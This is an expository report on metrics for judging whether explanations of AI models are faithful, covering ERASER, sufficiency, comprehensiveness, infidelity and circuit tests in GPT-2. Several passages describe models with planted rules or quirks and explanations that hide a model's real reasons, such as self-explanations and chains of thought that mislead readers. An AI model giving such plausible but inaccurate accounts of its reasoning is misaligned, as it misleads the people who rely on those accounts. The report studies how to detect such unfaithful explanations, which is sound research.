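# Whether Explanation Metrics Can Guide Research Without Agreement on What an Explanation Should Capture

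## What explanations and their metrics are for, and why convincing is not the same as accurate

AI models now in general use turn an input into an output through millions or billions of arithmetical steps, and a person who reads those steps learns almost nothing about why the output came out as it did. Research on explainability, also called interpretability, tries to produce explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave an output. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two practical reasons for wanting them. A clinician needs to know whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and United States law requires a lender who refuses credit to tell the applicant the principal reasons.

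This report discusses four kinds of explanation. A rationale is a subset of the input, such as a few words, that someone names as the basis of the output. If a spam filter blocks an email, the rationale might be the phrase "claim your prize now". An attribution is a list of numbers for how much each part of the input mattered. For a refused loan, it might give 0.6 to missed payments, 0.3 to income and 0.1 to length of employment. Keeping only the few parts with the highest numbers turns an attribution into a rationale. A circuit is a subset of a network's internal components that a researcher claims carries out a given behaviour. When a phone keyboard suggests a closing quotation mark, the circuit would be the few components that keep track of the open one. A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a chatbot might work out that 84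 divided by 3 is 28 before telling three friends what each owes for dinner.

Researchers who build methods for producing explanations use metrics to compare them. A metric is a procedure that gives an explanation a score, and its target is the property that the score should reflect. Anyone can compute an exam mark, but the mark may not reflect how well the pupil grasps the subject. Similarly, a metric's score may not reflect its target, and whether it does is the question of validity. Inconsistent terminology makes validity harder to judge. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the mathematical definitions in use and found that different papers call the same property "robustness", "stability" and sometimes even "fidelity", and that papers using the same word often compute different things.

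This matters because the metrics often disagree. A rank reversal occurs when two metrics rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues show that rank reversals can occur between any two of three well-known metrics, all of which are meant to measure how accurately an explanation represents the model. If a researcher spends a year raising the score on one metric while the score on another falls, the explanations may have improved in one respect and worsened in another, one of the metrics may be faulty, or the researcher may have learned only how to raise a score.

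### Two things one might want from an explanation

The oldest and clearest source of disagreement is that some metrics measure how convincing an explanation is and others measure how accurate it is. The standard definitions come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper about natural language processing (NLP). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other. The paper's example is a system with a separate text generator, trained on human-written explanations to produce similar ones for the model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because the generator was trained to sound like people, but nothing ensures that they reflect the computation behind the decision.

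Herman drew this distinction before Jacovi and Goldberg. *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability* (2017) separates "descriptive" explanations, which match the underlying model as closely as their format permits, from "persuasive" ones, which match it less closely in order to suit the user. Herman worried about research incentives. Users trust and understand models that fit their expectations, so if user studies decide which methods win, a method can eventually gain by resembling the user's mistaken view of the problem. Journals then publish the winning methods, and other researchers copy them.

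*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) concludes that even an objectively correct explanation can be unfaithful. It quotes the researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, who argues that a sound argument for the right answer describes the task, and the model may have reached the same answer in a different way.

### Scoring plausibility against human rationales

A simple way to measure plausibility is to ask people to mark the words that support the correct answer, then calculate how far the explanation's words overlap with the marked ones. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) turned this into a benchmark of seven datasets, each with human rationales. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking claims against source texts and drawing conclusions from reports of clinical trials.

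Take a film review that says the acting is fine but the plot is dull and slow. The annotator marks six words, "the plot is dull and slow". The explanation names three, "dull and slow". Precision is the share of the explanation's words that the annotator also marked, here 3/3 = 1. Recall is the share of the annotator's words that the explanation found, here 3/6 = 0.5. Token F1 (a token is a word or a piece of one) combines them as twice their product divided by their sum:

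F1 = 2 × (1 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.67

ERASER's other metric for rationales is intersection over union (IOU), the number of words in both selections divided by the number in either. Here the IOU is 3/6 = 0.5. The benchmark counts a passage as a match only if its IOU exceeds 0.5, so this explanation scores two thirds on the first metric and zero on this one. If it had also included the word "is", its IOU would have been 4/6 and it would have counted as a match.

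An attribution gives words scores but doesn't select a fixed set of them to compare with the annotators' choices. ERASER therefore ranks the words by score and computes precision and recall at each cut-off in the ranking. The area under the resulting precision-recall curve (AUPRC) is 1 if every word the annotators marked ranks above every word they didn't. Random scores get an AUPRC of 0.014 on the clinical-trial dataset, where the documents run to thousands of words, and 0.594 on CoS-E, a dataset of short commonsense questions. On CoS-E, random scores beat two of the three real methods, which is a good reason to be careful about quoting an AUPRC without its baseline.

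The ceiling set by human agreement also varies between datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, individual annotators reached an average F1 of only 0.617 against the majority of annotators, compared with 0.871 on the claim-checking dataset FEVER. *Evaluating Explanation Without Ground Truth in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2019) warns that annotations for complicated tasks may differ between groups of users, which would make the score depend on who the annotators were. The method also assumes that an explanation consists of pieces of the input. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) still lists F1, IOU and AUPRC as the metrics for such explanations, but questions whether they suit free-text explanations, which have no reference answer.

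The film-review calculation used only the explanation and the annotator's marks, not the model. If the model had called the review negative because of a stray comma, the F1 would still be 0.67. DeYoung and colleagues are clear about this, so they report other metrics for faithfulness, including comprehensiveness, which is how far the model's confidence falls when one removes the words that the explanation named. The table compares the two kinds of score for two methods. Attention scores come from weights that the network itself computes when it combines words. LIME repeatedly deletes words at random and fits a simple linear model to the effects. Higher is better in every column.

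| Dataset | Attention: AUPRC | LIME: AUPRC | Attention: comprehensiveness | LIME: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Movies | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

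On five of the seven datasets, attention agrees better with people, but LIME picks words whose removal hurts the model more. Differences between models cannot account for this reversal, because both methods explain the same trained model on each dataset. These results are averages over many inputs, and the gap in comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference is too small to rely on. The reversal is easy to explain because the metrics have different targets, as their designers say. The two targets do not always conflict, since LIME does better on both for FEVER and e-SNLI. DeYoung and colleagues declined to favor any one metric and called their leaderboard a "results board" for that reason.

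### The judge and the risk score

Jacovi and Goldberg use an example from criminal justice to explain why the difference between convincing and accurate explanations matters. A judge sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached its prediction. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case.

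Suppose a model based its prediction on the defendant's postcode, but the explanation cites three earlier convictions. A judge who would have rejected a prediction based on postcode has no reason to object to this one or to check it. The judge would at least have questioned an inaccurate explanation that looked implausible, and would have known they didn't understand an accurate one that nobody could follow. So if someone mistakes a metric of plausibility for a metric of faithfulness, the explanations that do the most harm will get the best scores.

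Such explanations can arise without malice. In a follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a two-part model in which a selector picks out some words and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Training rewards the selector for matching human rationales. Its input is a review by someone who enjoyed a film about the history of Iran and was only "disappointed" that it was short. Suppose that in the training data the word "Iran" goes with negative reviews even more reliably than "disappointed" does, but annotators never mark it because they do not like to give a country's name as a reason. The selector then predicts "negative" from "Iran" but passes only "disappointed" to the predictor. Overlap with the human rationale would be perfect, and the developer would conclude that the model had made an innocent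 mistake about one ambiguous word.

Convincing but inaccurate explanations have become more common now that language models explain themselves in fluent prose. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way these models learn favours plausibility, and that most evaluations of their self-explanations also measure plausibility. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two studies from the same year in which people often found a model's self-explanation persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong. *State over Tokens* (2025) cites several earlier experiments showing that chains of thought can also mislead, because the text can give a valid path to the answer while leaving out factors that affected the answer.

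*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) estimates how often explanations mislead. In its experiments, other models read a model's self-explanation and predicted what that model would do. An explanation counted as highly misleading if it led every predictor to the wrong prediction. About 15% of explanations from two small models met that standard, as did about 7% of those from frontier models. The paper also finds that self-explanations improve prediction on average.

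### Can people judge faithfulness?

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude from this distinction that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People who need an explanation don't already understand the model, so they can only compare the explanation with their own idea of how the task should be done. Their judgement therefore measures how well the explanation fits that idea, which is plausibility. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg reject tests that rely on human-provided correct answers, noting that a good method must also explain a model's mistakes. Nor do they exempt models whose designers call them "inherently interpretable", because they regard that label as a claim that still needs checking.

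*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) describes language models retrained so that the words that influenced an explanation would better match the words that influenced the answer. In a small study, three graduate students rated 80 explanations for plausibility. The average was 2.92 out of 3 for the original models and 2.88 for the retrained ones. These averages were too close to the maximum to reflect any improvement in faithfulness, and the paper acknowledges that faithfulness depends on internal signals that annotators cannot see.

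*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, found a positive correlation between plausibility, as rated by GPT-4o, and a faithfulness score based on interventions on the model's internal activity. But the sample was small, as the paper notes, and larger models tended to produce explanations that were better on both measures. That could produce a correlation across models even if plausibility did not help distinguish a single model's faithful explanations from its unfaithful ones.

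The argument holds so far, but its opening premise covers only models that somebody wants explained, not models built as tests. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, built such test models by planting a rule in the training data. They invented words that did not occur in the original dataset, inserted them into sampled examples and made them determine the label. For example, a review containing a certain word would be negative whatever else it said. They trained one model on the modified data and another on the original data. On a test set where every example contained the planted word, models trained on the modified data scored close to 100%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, which is chance. Nothing else in those texts predicts the label, so the model trained on the modified data must be using the planted word, and a faithful attribution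 ought to rank that word highest.

Because the planted words are known, researchers can score attribution methods by the share they find, and the scores differ widely. One method ranks words by the size of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with each word's numerical representation. For BERT, a widely used language model, it found at least 99% of the planted words on seven of nine datasets. A closely related method, which multiplies the gradient by the representation, found all the single-word plants in an older type of network but only 29% of them in BERT on one of the datasets. Checking whether the highlighted words seemed sensible could not have revealed these differences.

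The argument therefore does not fully support the rule drawn from it. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, but they can if they know part of what the model does from another source. Testing the method on a model people understand is useful even though they do not need that model explained, because the method will later be used to explain models that nobody understands. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) states the general requirement that a check must be able to refute the explanation and must rest on something the explanation cannot influence. A rule planted in the test model meets both conditions.

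Bastings and colleagues say that their model remains largely a black box, since they know one rule it follows and little else. Results on a model built for testing also may not carry over to one that acquired its behaviour differently. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models, such as bringing up submarines whenever the conversation turns military. They used seven training methods and matched the resulting models so that each showed its quirk about equally often. The training method still strongly affected how easily interpretability tools could detect the quirk, and more realistic training often made it harder to find. The experimenter also knows only the planted behaviour in these models, not the mechanism behind it.

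### Three assumptions beneath the tests

Nobody has planted anything in most models, so researchers must rely on indirect evidence of how those models make decisions. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, much as the 2020 literature did, that the decision process cannot be observed directly and that researchers therefore use different proxies, each resting on its own assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg grouped the tests they found under three such assumptions. They reported these as the field's working definitions and left the debate about their merits for later work, but each has a counterexample.

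Two models can make the same predictions by reasoning in different ways. This contradicts the *model assumption*, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, a method that gives different explanations for two models with identical outputs must be unfaithful. But suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both return 5,050, and they agree for every other upper limit, yet a faithful explanation of one would be a false explanation of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg's follow-up gives an example from language, in which two imaginary models read a long, mixed review of a book holder and call it positive. In one model, the selector has already determined the verdict and passes on only the word "nice"; in the other, it passes on a fair summary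 and leaves the decision to the predictor. The shortcut experiments show something similar in trained networks. BERT models with and without a planted rule differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points on ordinary reviews, so ordinary test data gave almost no sign that one of them had learned an extra way of deciding.

The *prediction assumption* applies the same idea to a single model, which is assumed to make the same decision on two very similar inputs if and only if it reasons the same way about both. Robustness tests depend on this assumption. They change the input slightly, confirm that the output stays the same, and lower the method's score if the explanation changes. Earlier work on film reviews, described by Bastings and colleagues, provides evidence against the assumption. Sentiment classifiers learned to ignore most of the text whenever it contained an explicit rating such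 as "3 out of 10". If that rating is added to the end of a scathing review, the two versions are nearly identical and both are classified as negative, but the model relies on the prose in the original and on the rating in the edited version. A faithful explanation would have to change, and a robustness test would penalise it for doing so.

The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Attributions need something like it, because a single number per word makes sense only if each word contributes a fixed amount. Tests that delete or keep the top-ranked words, such as sufficiency and comprehensiveness, also rely on it. Bastings and colleagues deliberately built a counterexample. In one version of their planted rule, an indicator word fixes the label only if a second special word appears in the same text. In slightly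 idealised numbers, the model is 100% confident when both words are present and 50% confident otherwise. Deleting either word lowers confidence by 50 points, and so does deleting both, whereas independent contributions would have produced a 100-point drop. In another version, the same two words yield opposite labels depending on which comes first, which importance scores for the individual words cannot express.

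The counterexamples to the first two assumptions show that certain tests can lead us to reject a faithful explanation. The failure of linearity is less serious in practice, since the gradient-size method mentioned above still ranked both planted words at the top for BERT almost every time. An attribution can identify the right words even though it can't represent the rule that connects them, and the words may be enough for a developer looking for a bug.

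### Faithfulness by degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that when someone proposes a method of explanation, someone else finds a case where it violates an assumption behind tests of faithfulness and declares the method unfaithful. They expected this to go on indefinitely, because explanations are approximations and so lose information. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", and asked the field to work out when a method is faithful enough to be useful instead of whether it is faithful at all. The degree of faithfulness might vary between models and tasks, so that a method could be useful for film reviews but not for question answering. It might also vary within a single model, so that one could trust the explanations for some region of inputs, or even for one input, but not for the rest.

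They infer too quickly that an explanation is unfaithful because it loses information. Such an explanation is incomplete, but it can still be true. For example, "the word 'dull' mattered" is true of many different processes. Whether an omission counts against an explanation's faithfulness depends on what the explanation was presented as covering.

The follow-up paper comes close to conceding this when it calls the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete". Its evidence concerns the two-part models described earlier, in which the predictor sees only the selected words. DeYoung and colleagues, like much of the field, had treated the rationales of such models as faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate classifier on the *positions* of the selected words and hid the words themselves. For one such model, on a news dataset with four topics, the classifier guessed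 the model's decision 42.4% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. So the positions alone carry some information about the decision. As they note, this does not prove that the predictor uses that information, but nothing in the design prevents it. A reader who sees highlighted words assumes that their meaning led to the decision. If their positions did instead, the rationale would accurately record the predictor's input but mislead the reader about the reason for the decision.

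Later work has taken up the call to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and some of it also tries to supply the missing claim. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only relative to a given model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict, to within the tolerance, what those interventions do to the output, and the model must have been trained on such altered inputs. An attribution can miss this standard by a little or a lot. The definition also requires someone to choose the interventions. Two researchers who choose differently will each have a sensible graded scale, but the scales may rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

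### When plausibility is the right aim

Jacovi and Goldberg consider both plausibility and faithfulness useful, but for different purposes. In a follow-up, they are more critical of pursuing plausibility and call it an ethical issue. They argue that people who ask for an explanation want to understand the decision, not to be persuaded that it was right, so a system that aims to persuade has a different goal from its user.

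That seems right only when an explanation is presented as a report of the model's own reasons. A pupil who asks a chatbot why the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees wants a good proof, not an account of how the network arrived at the number. Bastings and colleagues mention text annotation as another case. If software highlights the passages that bear on a label so that a human annotator can work faster, the goal is agreement with human judgement, which overlap with human rationales measures.

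An explanation is harder to produce when it must be both faithful to the model and understandable to its audience. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) describes how such explanations can be accurate but unusable, or accessible but only loosely connected to the model. Herman had proposed separating the two aims. The researcher first produces the most accurate explanation the format allows, without regard to the reader, and measures its accuracy. Only then does the researcher adapt it for the reader. In her example, the researcher cuts a decision tree, a flowchart of yes/no questions, from forty questions deep to ten so that a person can understand it. Comparing the shorter tree with the full one shows how much accuracy the cut lost.

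## Sufficiency and comprehensiveness: tests that keep or delete part of the input

Herman's proposal requires a way to measure an explanation's accuracy. For rationales, researchers usually edit the input, run the model again and see how the output changes. DeYoung and colleagues included two tests of this kind in ERASER. Both start from s(x), the probability the model assigns to its predicted class given the full input x.

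sufficiency = s(x) − s(rationale alone)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x with the rationale deleted)

Both formulas use the model's confidence in the class it predicted for the full input, even if it would predict a different class for the edited text. Suppose the model predicts that a review is positive. Its confidence in "positive" is 0.90 on the full review, 0.85 on the rationale alone and 0.30 on the review without the rationale. Sufficiency is then 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. Lower is better for sufficiency and higher is better for comprehensiveness, so the name "sufficiency" is awkward because a highly sufficient rationale gets a low score.

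Either score can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the rationale, which DeYoung and colleagues call counterintuitive if the rationale was really the reason for the prediction. Negative sufficiency means the model was more confident when given only the rationale than when given the whole text. On BoolQ, whose documents average more than 3,500 tokens, LIME's average sufficiency was −0.154.

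To score an attribution, the researcher must first turn it into a rationale. DeYoung and colleagues suggest keeping as many top-ranked words as human annotators marked on average in that dataset. They also average the scores over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and the comprehensiveness figures in the earlier table are averages of this kind. The rationale's length must be controlled because a rationale containing the entire input has a sufficiency of exactly 0, and its comprehensiveness is usually close to the maximum, since deleting it leaves the model with no input.

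### Two words and two models

Suppose only two words in a review matter, "superb" and "moving". Model A is 95% confident that the review is positive if either word is present, and 50% confident otherwise. Model B is 95% confident only if both are present. An explanation method names "superb" as the rationale for each model.

| | Model A (either word is enough) | Model B (both words are needed) |
|---|---|---|
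| Confidence with both words | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Confidence with "superb" alone | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Confidence with "superb" deleted | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Sufficiency of "superb" (low is good) | 0 | 0.45 |
| Comprehensiveness of "superb" (high is good) | 0 | 0.45 |

All four of the rationale's scores are correct. For model A, it gets the best possible sufficiency score but fails on comprehensiveness. For model B, it fails on sufficiency but gets the best comprehensiveness score available for this review.

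The verdicts differ because each test checks a different claim. A researcher who uses sufficiency takes the rationale to mean that these words were enough for the output, while one who uses comprehensiveness takes it to mean that the output depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues point out that a rationale can be read either way. For the word "superb", only the sufficiency claim is true of model A, and only the comprehensiveness claim is true of model B.

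DeYoung and colleagues wanted comprehensiveness to capture whether the rationale includes *all* the features needed for the prediction, but the formula doesn't quite do that. In model B, "superb" gets the top score of 0.45 although it leaves out a word that the model needs just as much. Deleting the rationale exposes an omitted word if that word can replace the named one, as in model A, but the sufficiency test is needed if the two words only work together, as in model B. This is a good reason to run both tests, even for someone who cares about only one of the two claims.

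Running both tests still leaves gaps. The rationale "superb, moving" gets the best available scores for both models, a sufficiency of 0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.45, but these scores don't show whether a model needs one of the words or both. Neither test penalises padding, either. If someone adds the word "the" to the rationale and the model ignores it, both scores stay the same. In *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) distinguish two faults in the explanations that language models give for their answers. An incomplete explanation omits factors that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites factors that didn't. Padding is a form of unsoundness, and only a limit on length discourages it.

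Keeping only the rationale is the same as deleting everything else, so the sufficiency of a rationale equals the comprehensiveness of the rest of the text. If two rationales cover the whole text without overlapping, both tests must therefore rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ only when the rationales overlap or together leave out part of the text, which is true of almost every pair a researcher would want to compare.

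Such disagreements appear in ERASER's own results. When DeYoung and colleagues compared attention scores with gradient scores, gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them. On MultiRC, for instance, attention scored 0.052 on sufficiency (lower is better) against 0.064 for gradients, and 0.036 on comprehensiveness (higher is better) against 0.077. The sufficiency gaps on these five datasets are at most 0.015, so each is weak evidence on its own. A comparison with random scores on e-SNLI gives stronger evidence. Attention did slightly better than chance on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081) and clearly worse on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487).

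### Infidelity, and three metrics with three winners

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the order of the numbers in an attribution. If a loan model's attribution is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, changing it to 0.9, 0.08 and 0.02 would leave both scores unchanged. Infidelity, which Chih-Kuan Yeh and others proposed in 2019, also tests the sizes of the numbers. The researcher makes many small edits to the input, uses the attribution to predict how much each edit will lower the model's output, and compares each prediction with the actual drop.

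infidelity = average over the edits of (predicted fall − observed fall)²

For an edit that deletes some words, the predicted fall in output is the sum of those words' numbers. Lower infidelity is better. A catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, groups infidelity with several metrics that compare attributions with observed changes in output. Many of these use correlation instead of squared error. Correlation ignores scale, so an attribution whose numbers are all ten times too large can still correlate perfectly with the observed changes, even though its infidelity would be very high.

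The result also depends on which edits the researcher chooses. If the edits delete one word at a time, model A's confidence never falls, so the attribution with zero infidelity gives "superb" and "moving" scores of 0, as if neither mattered. For model B, the best attribution gives each word 0.45. If the researcher adds an edit that deletes both words, which lowers either model's confidence by 0.45, and weights the three edits equally, the best attribution gives each word 0.15 in model A and 0.30 in model B. The lowest possible infidelity is then 0.0225 for both models, because the linearity assumption fails and no fixed pair of scores fits all three falls in confidence.

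Shanklin and colleagues constructed a case with three candidate attributions in which a different one scores best on each of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Their model is an invented scoring function over four features that are each present or absent, and its score is 20 when all four are present. Deleting only feature 1 lowers the score by 12, and deleting only feature 2, 3 or 4 lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, the rationale is the two features with the highest attributions. The edits for infidelity delete one feature at a time.

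| Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Rationale | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | Features 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Features 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Features 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The attribution 12, 3, 2, 1 has an infidelity of 0 because its values equal the four observed falls. The attribution 2, 4, 3, 1 is off by 10, 1, 1 and 0, so its infidelity is the average of the squared errors, 102/4 = 25.5.

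The sufficiency scores explain why the attribution that does best on infidelity does so badly on the other tests. Features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 20 − 19 = 1, while features 2 and 3 produce 7 and features 3 and 4 produce 6. When all four features are present, removing feature 1 lowers the score more than removing any other feature, yet feature 1 adds almost nothing when only feature 2 is present. Deleting one feature at a time measures its value alongside all the others, which keeping or deleting a pair does not. A researcher who wants one number for how much feature 1 mattered therefore has to specify which other features are present.

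The function is well behaved. Adding a feature never lowers its score, and dividing every score by 20 would turn the scores into probabilities without changing any ranking. Deletion also has an exact meaning, because the function has a defined value for every combination of features. Noise or faulty measurement can't explain the disagreement. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice between such metrics should depend on the setting in which people use an explanation.

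### Edited inputs that the model has never met

A real classifier trained on whole reviews may never have seen a text containing only the word "superb", or a review with words missing. Researchers call such inputs out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data, and worry that a model's response to them reflects their unfamiliarity as much as the missing words.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) is the standard reference on this problem for text. In its simplest example, someone trains BERT to classify single words as positive or negative, then measures a word's importance by how far the model's confidence falls when a placeholder token replaces the word. The placeholder never occurred in the data for this training, so the model's output for it, which enters every word's importance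 score, depends largely on incidental factors such as the random seed and the settings the developer chose.

The 2019 paper that introduced ROAR argued that a fall in performance could come from either lost information or unfamiliar input, and that one cannot tell which. Hase and colleagues don't accept this for a single trained model, because the researcher changed nothing except the replaced words, so replacing them caused the fall. They object instead that readers expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from its data and don't expect it to depend on the random starting point. They call scores that depend on it "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

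This seems the better argument because it identifies a false belief that the score would produce. The score correctly describes how the model responds to an odd string, but the reader wanted to know about the review.

Hase and colleagues then measured how much the manner of deletion matters. They compared five ways of removing a word:

- cutting it out and closing the gap
- putting the placeholder in its position
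- setting its numerical representation to zero
- making the network's attention skip it
- averaging the model's predictions over substitutes proposed by another language model

They trained ten copies each of BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two datasets and removed the same randomly chosen words in each of the five ways. They took higher remaining accuracy as a sign that the edited texts were less foreign to the model. Skipping the word and using the placeholder preserved accuracy best. Setting representations to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than the placeholder did. A sufficiency score therefore depends partly on how words are removed, which is unrelated to the explanation being tested.

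Their remedy, Counterfactual Training, makes edited inputs familiar to the model. Each training batch also includes a copy of every text in it, with most of the words removed at random and the original label kept. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets. Accuracy on edited texts improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between ways of deleting words almost disappeared.

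The explanation scores changed too, sometimes enough to reorder the methods. Anchors looks for a few words that almost always preserve the prediction. On SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, Anchors looked better than LIME for ordinarily trained models, with a sufficiency of 11.9 points against 20.0 (lower is better). For the retrained models, LIME looked better, with 27.1 points against 31.0 for Anchors. The margins of error are about two points or less, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

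On four other datasets, unfamiliar inputs affected comprehensiveness more than sufficiency, even though Hase and colleagues keep as little as 5% of the text when they measure sufficiency. LIME's comprehensiveness fell by between 11 and 16 points, while its sufficiency moved by less than four. A good part of the original comprehensiveness score on those datasets apparently came from how the models reacted to damaged text.

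This remedy produces a new model, which may reach its decisions differently from the old one. Counterfactual Training rewards a correct guess from a fragment. If model B were trained often enough on "superb" alone with the label "positive", it could learn to answer from one word, and would then behave more like model A. The tests might give trustworthy scores for the new model but little information about the old one. Hase and colleagues would reply that people should deploy the retrained model as well as explain it. That is reasonable for a developer who is still building a system, but it doesn't help an auditor who must examine a finished one.

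Most later work varies the same idea. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) notes that models like BERT are usually trained with 12% or 15% of words hidden, while deletion tests hide anywhere from none to all of them. It trains the model further on texts with hidden words, then uses a statistical test to check that the edited inputs resemble the training data. *F-Fidelity* (2024) also trains the model further and reports that this "significantly mitigates" the problem.

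Another approach is to fill the holes convincingly, but their shape can still reveal the class. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) attributes this finding to a method called ROAD. Deleting every pixel of a cat, for example, leaves a cat-shaped hole. Jacovi and Goldberg's classifier exploited a similar leak when it predicted decisions partly from the positions of selected words. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* regenerates the input without the element in question and, as a control, deletes the same number of elements at random.

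None of this has become standard. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still replaces words with placeholders in both kinds of test. However, it matches the number of hidden words when it compares single words with pairs of words and pairs of phrases as explanations, because longer explanations would otherwise benefit from length alone.

### What circuit researchers call faithfulness

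Researchers who study circuits run much the same tests on a network's components, but under different names. The best-known case is *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences about one person giving something to another. In their main example, Mary and John go to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured performance as the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one, which averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

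Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some of the heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. To test the circuit, they disabled all the other heads. Setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, so they replaced it with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This keeps information about grammar and removes information about who received the drink. Choosing how to disable a head resembles choosing how to delete a word from the input.

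If F(M) is the performance of the full model and F(C) is the performance of the circuit alone, their definition is:

faithfulness = |F(M) − F(C)|

The result was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. Apart from the absolute value, this is the sufficiency formula with components in place of words. It measures whether the circuit can perform the task alone, and a circuit can pass without including everything the model uses.

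Wang and colleagues make this point themselves, using an imagined model with two identical circuits, either of which produces the right answer. Naming one circuit is enough for a perfect faithfulness score, though the model uses both. The example is the same as model A, with circuits in place of words, and GPT-2 contains something similar. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, performance fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named "backup name movers", took over the copying. Someone relying on comprehensiveness alone would have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

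They therefore added two further criteria. *Completeness* requires the circuit and the full model to respond alike to damage. For every set K of components within the circuit, the following gap should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is empty, this is the faithfulness formula. If K is the whole circuit, it compares an empty circuit with a model that has lost the circuit, which is in effect a comprehensiveness test. The test also covers every choice of K in between. In the example with two identical circuits, taking K to be the named one empties the circuit while the model still works, which shows that the explanation left out the second circuit.

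*Minimality* deals with padding. For each component v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other components such that removing v as well as K makes a real difference:

minimality score of v = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The criterion includes the set K because a component with a duplicate appears useless until the duplicate is removed. The criterion detects the fault that Luo and colleagues call unsoundness, which sufficiency and comprehensiveness miss.

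Every head in the circuit passed minimality, with an effect of at least 1% of the model's performance, though some effects were small. Completeness results were mixed. There are too many possible sets K to check them all. Random sets and sets consisting of one whole class of heads produced small gaps, but a search that built K one component at a time to maximize the gap found one of 3.09, most of the original 3.56. So the circuit still leaves out something important, and the sets that reveal this had no obvious interpretation.

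Wang and colleagues also tested a cruder circuit that lacked the backup heads and some others. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full proposed circuit, so a researcher who tried only to improve faithfulness would have kept it. But tests with random sets K easily showed that it was less complete.

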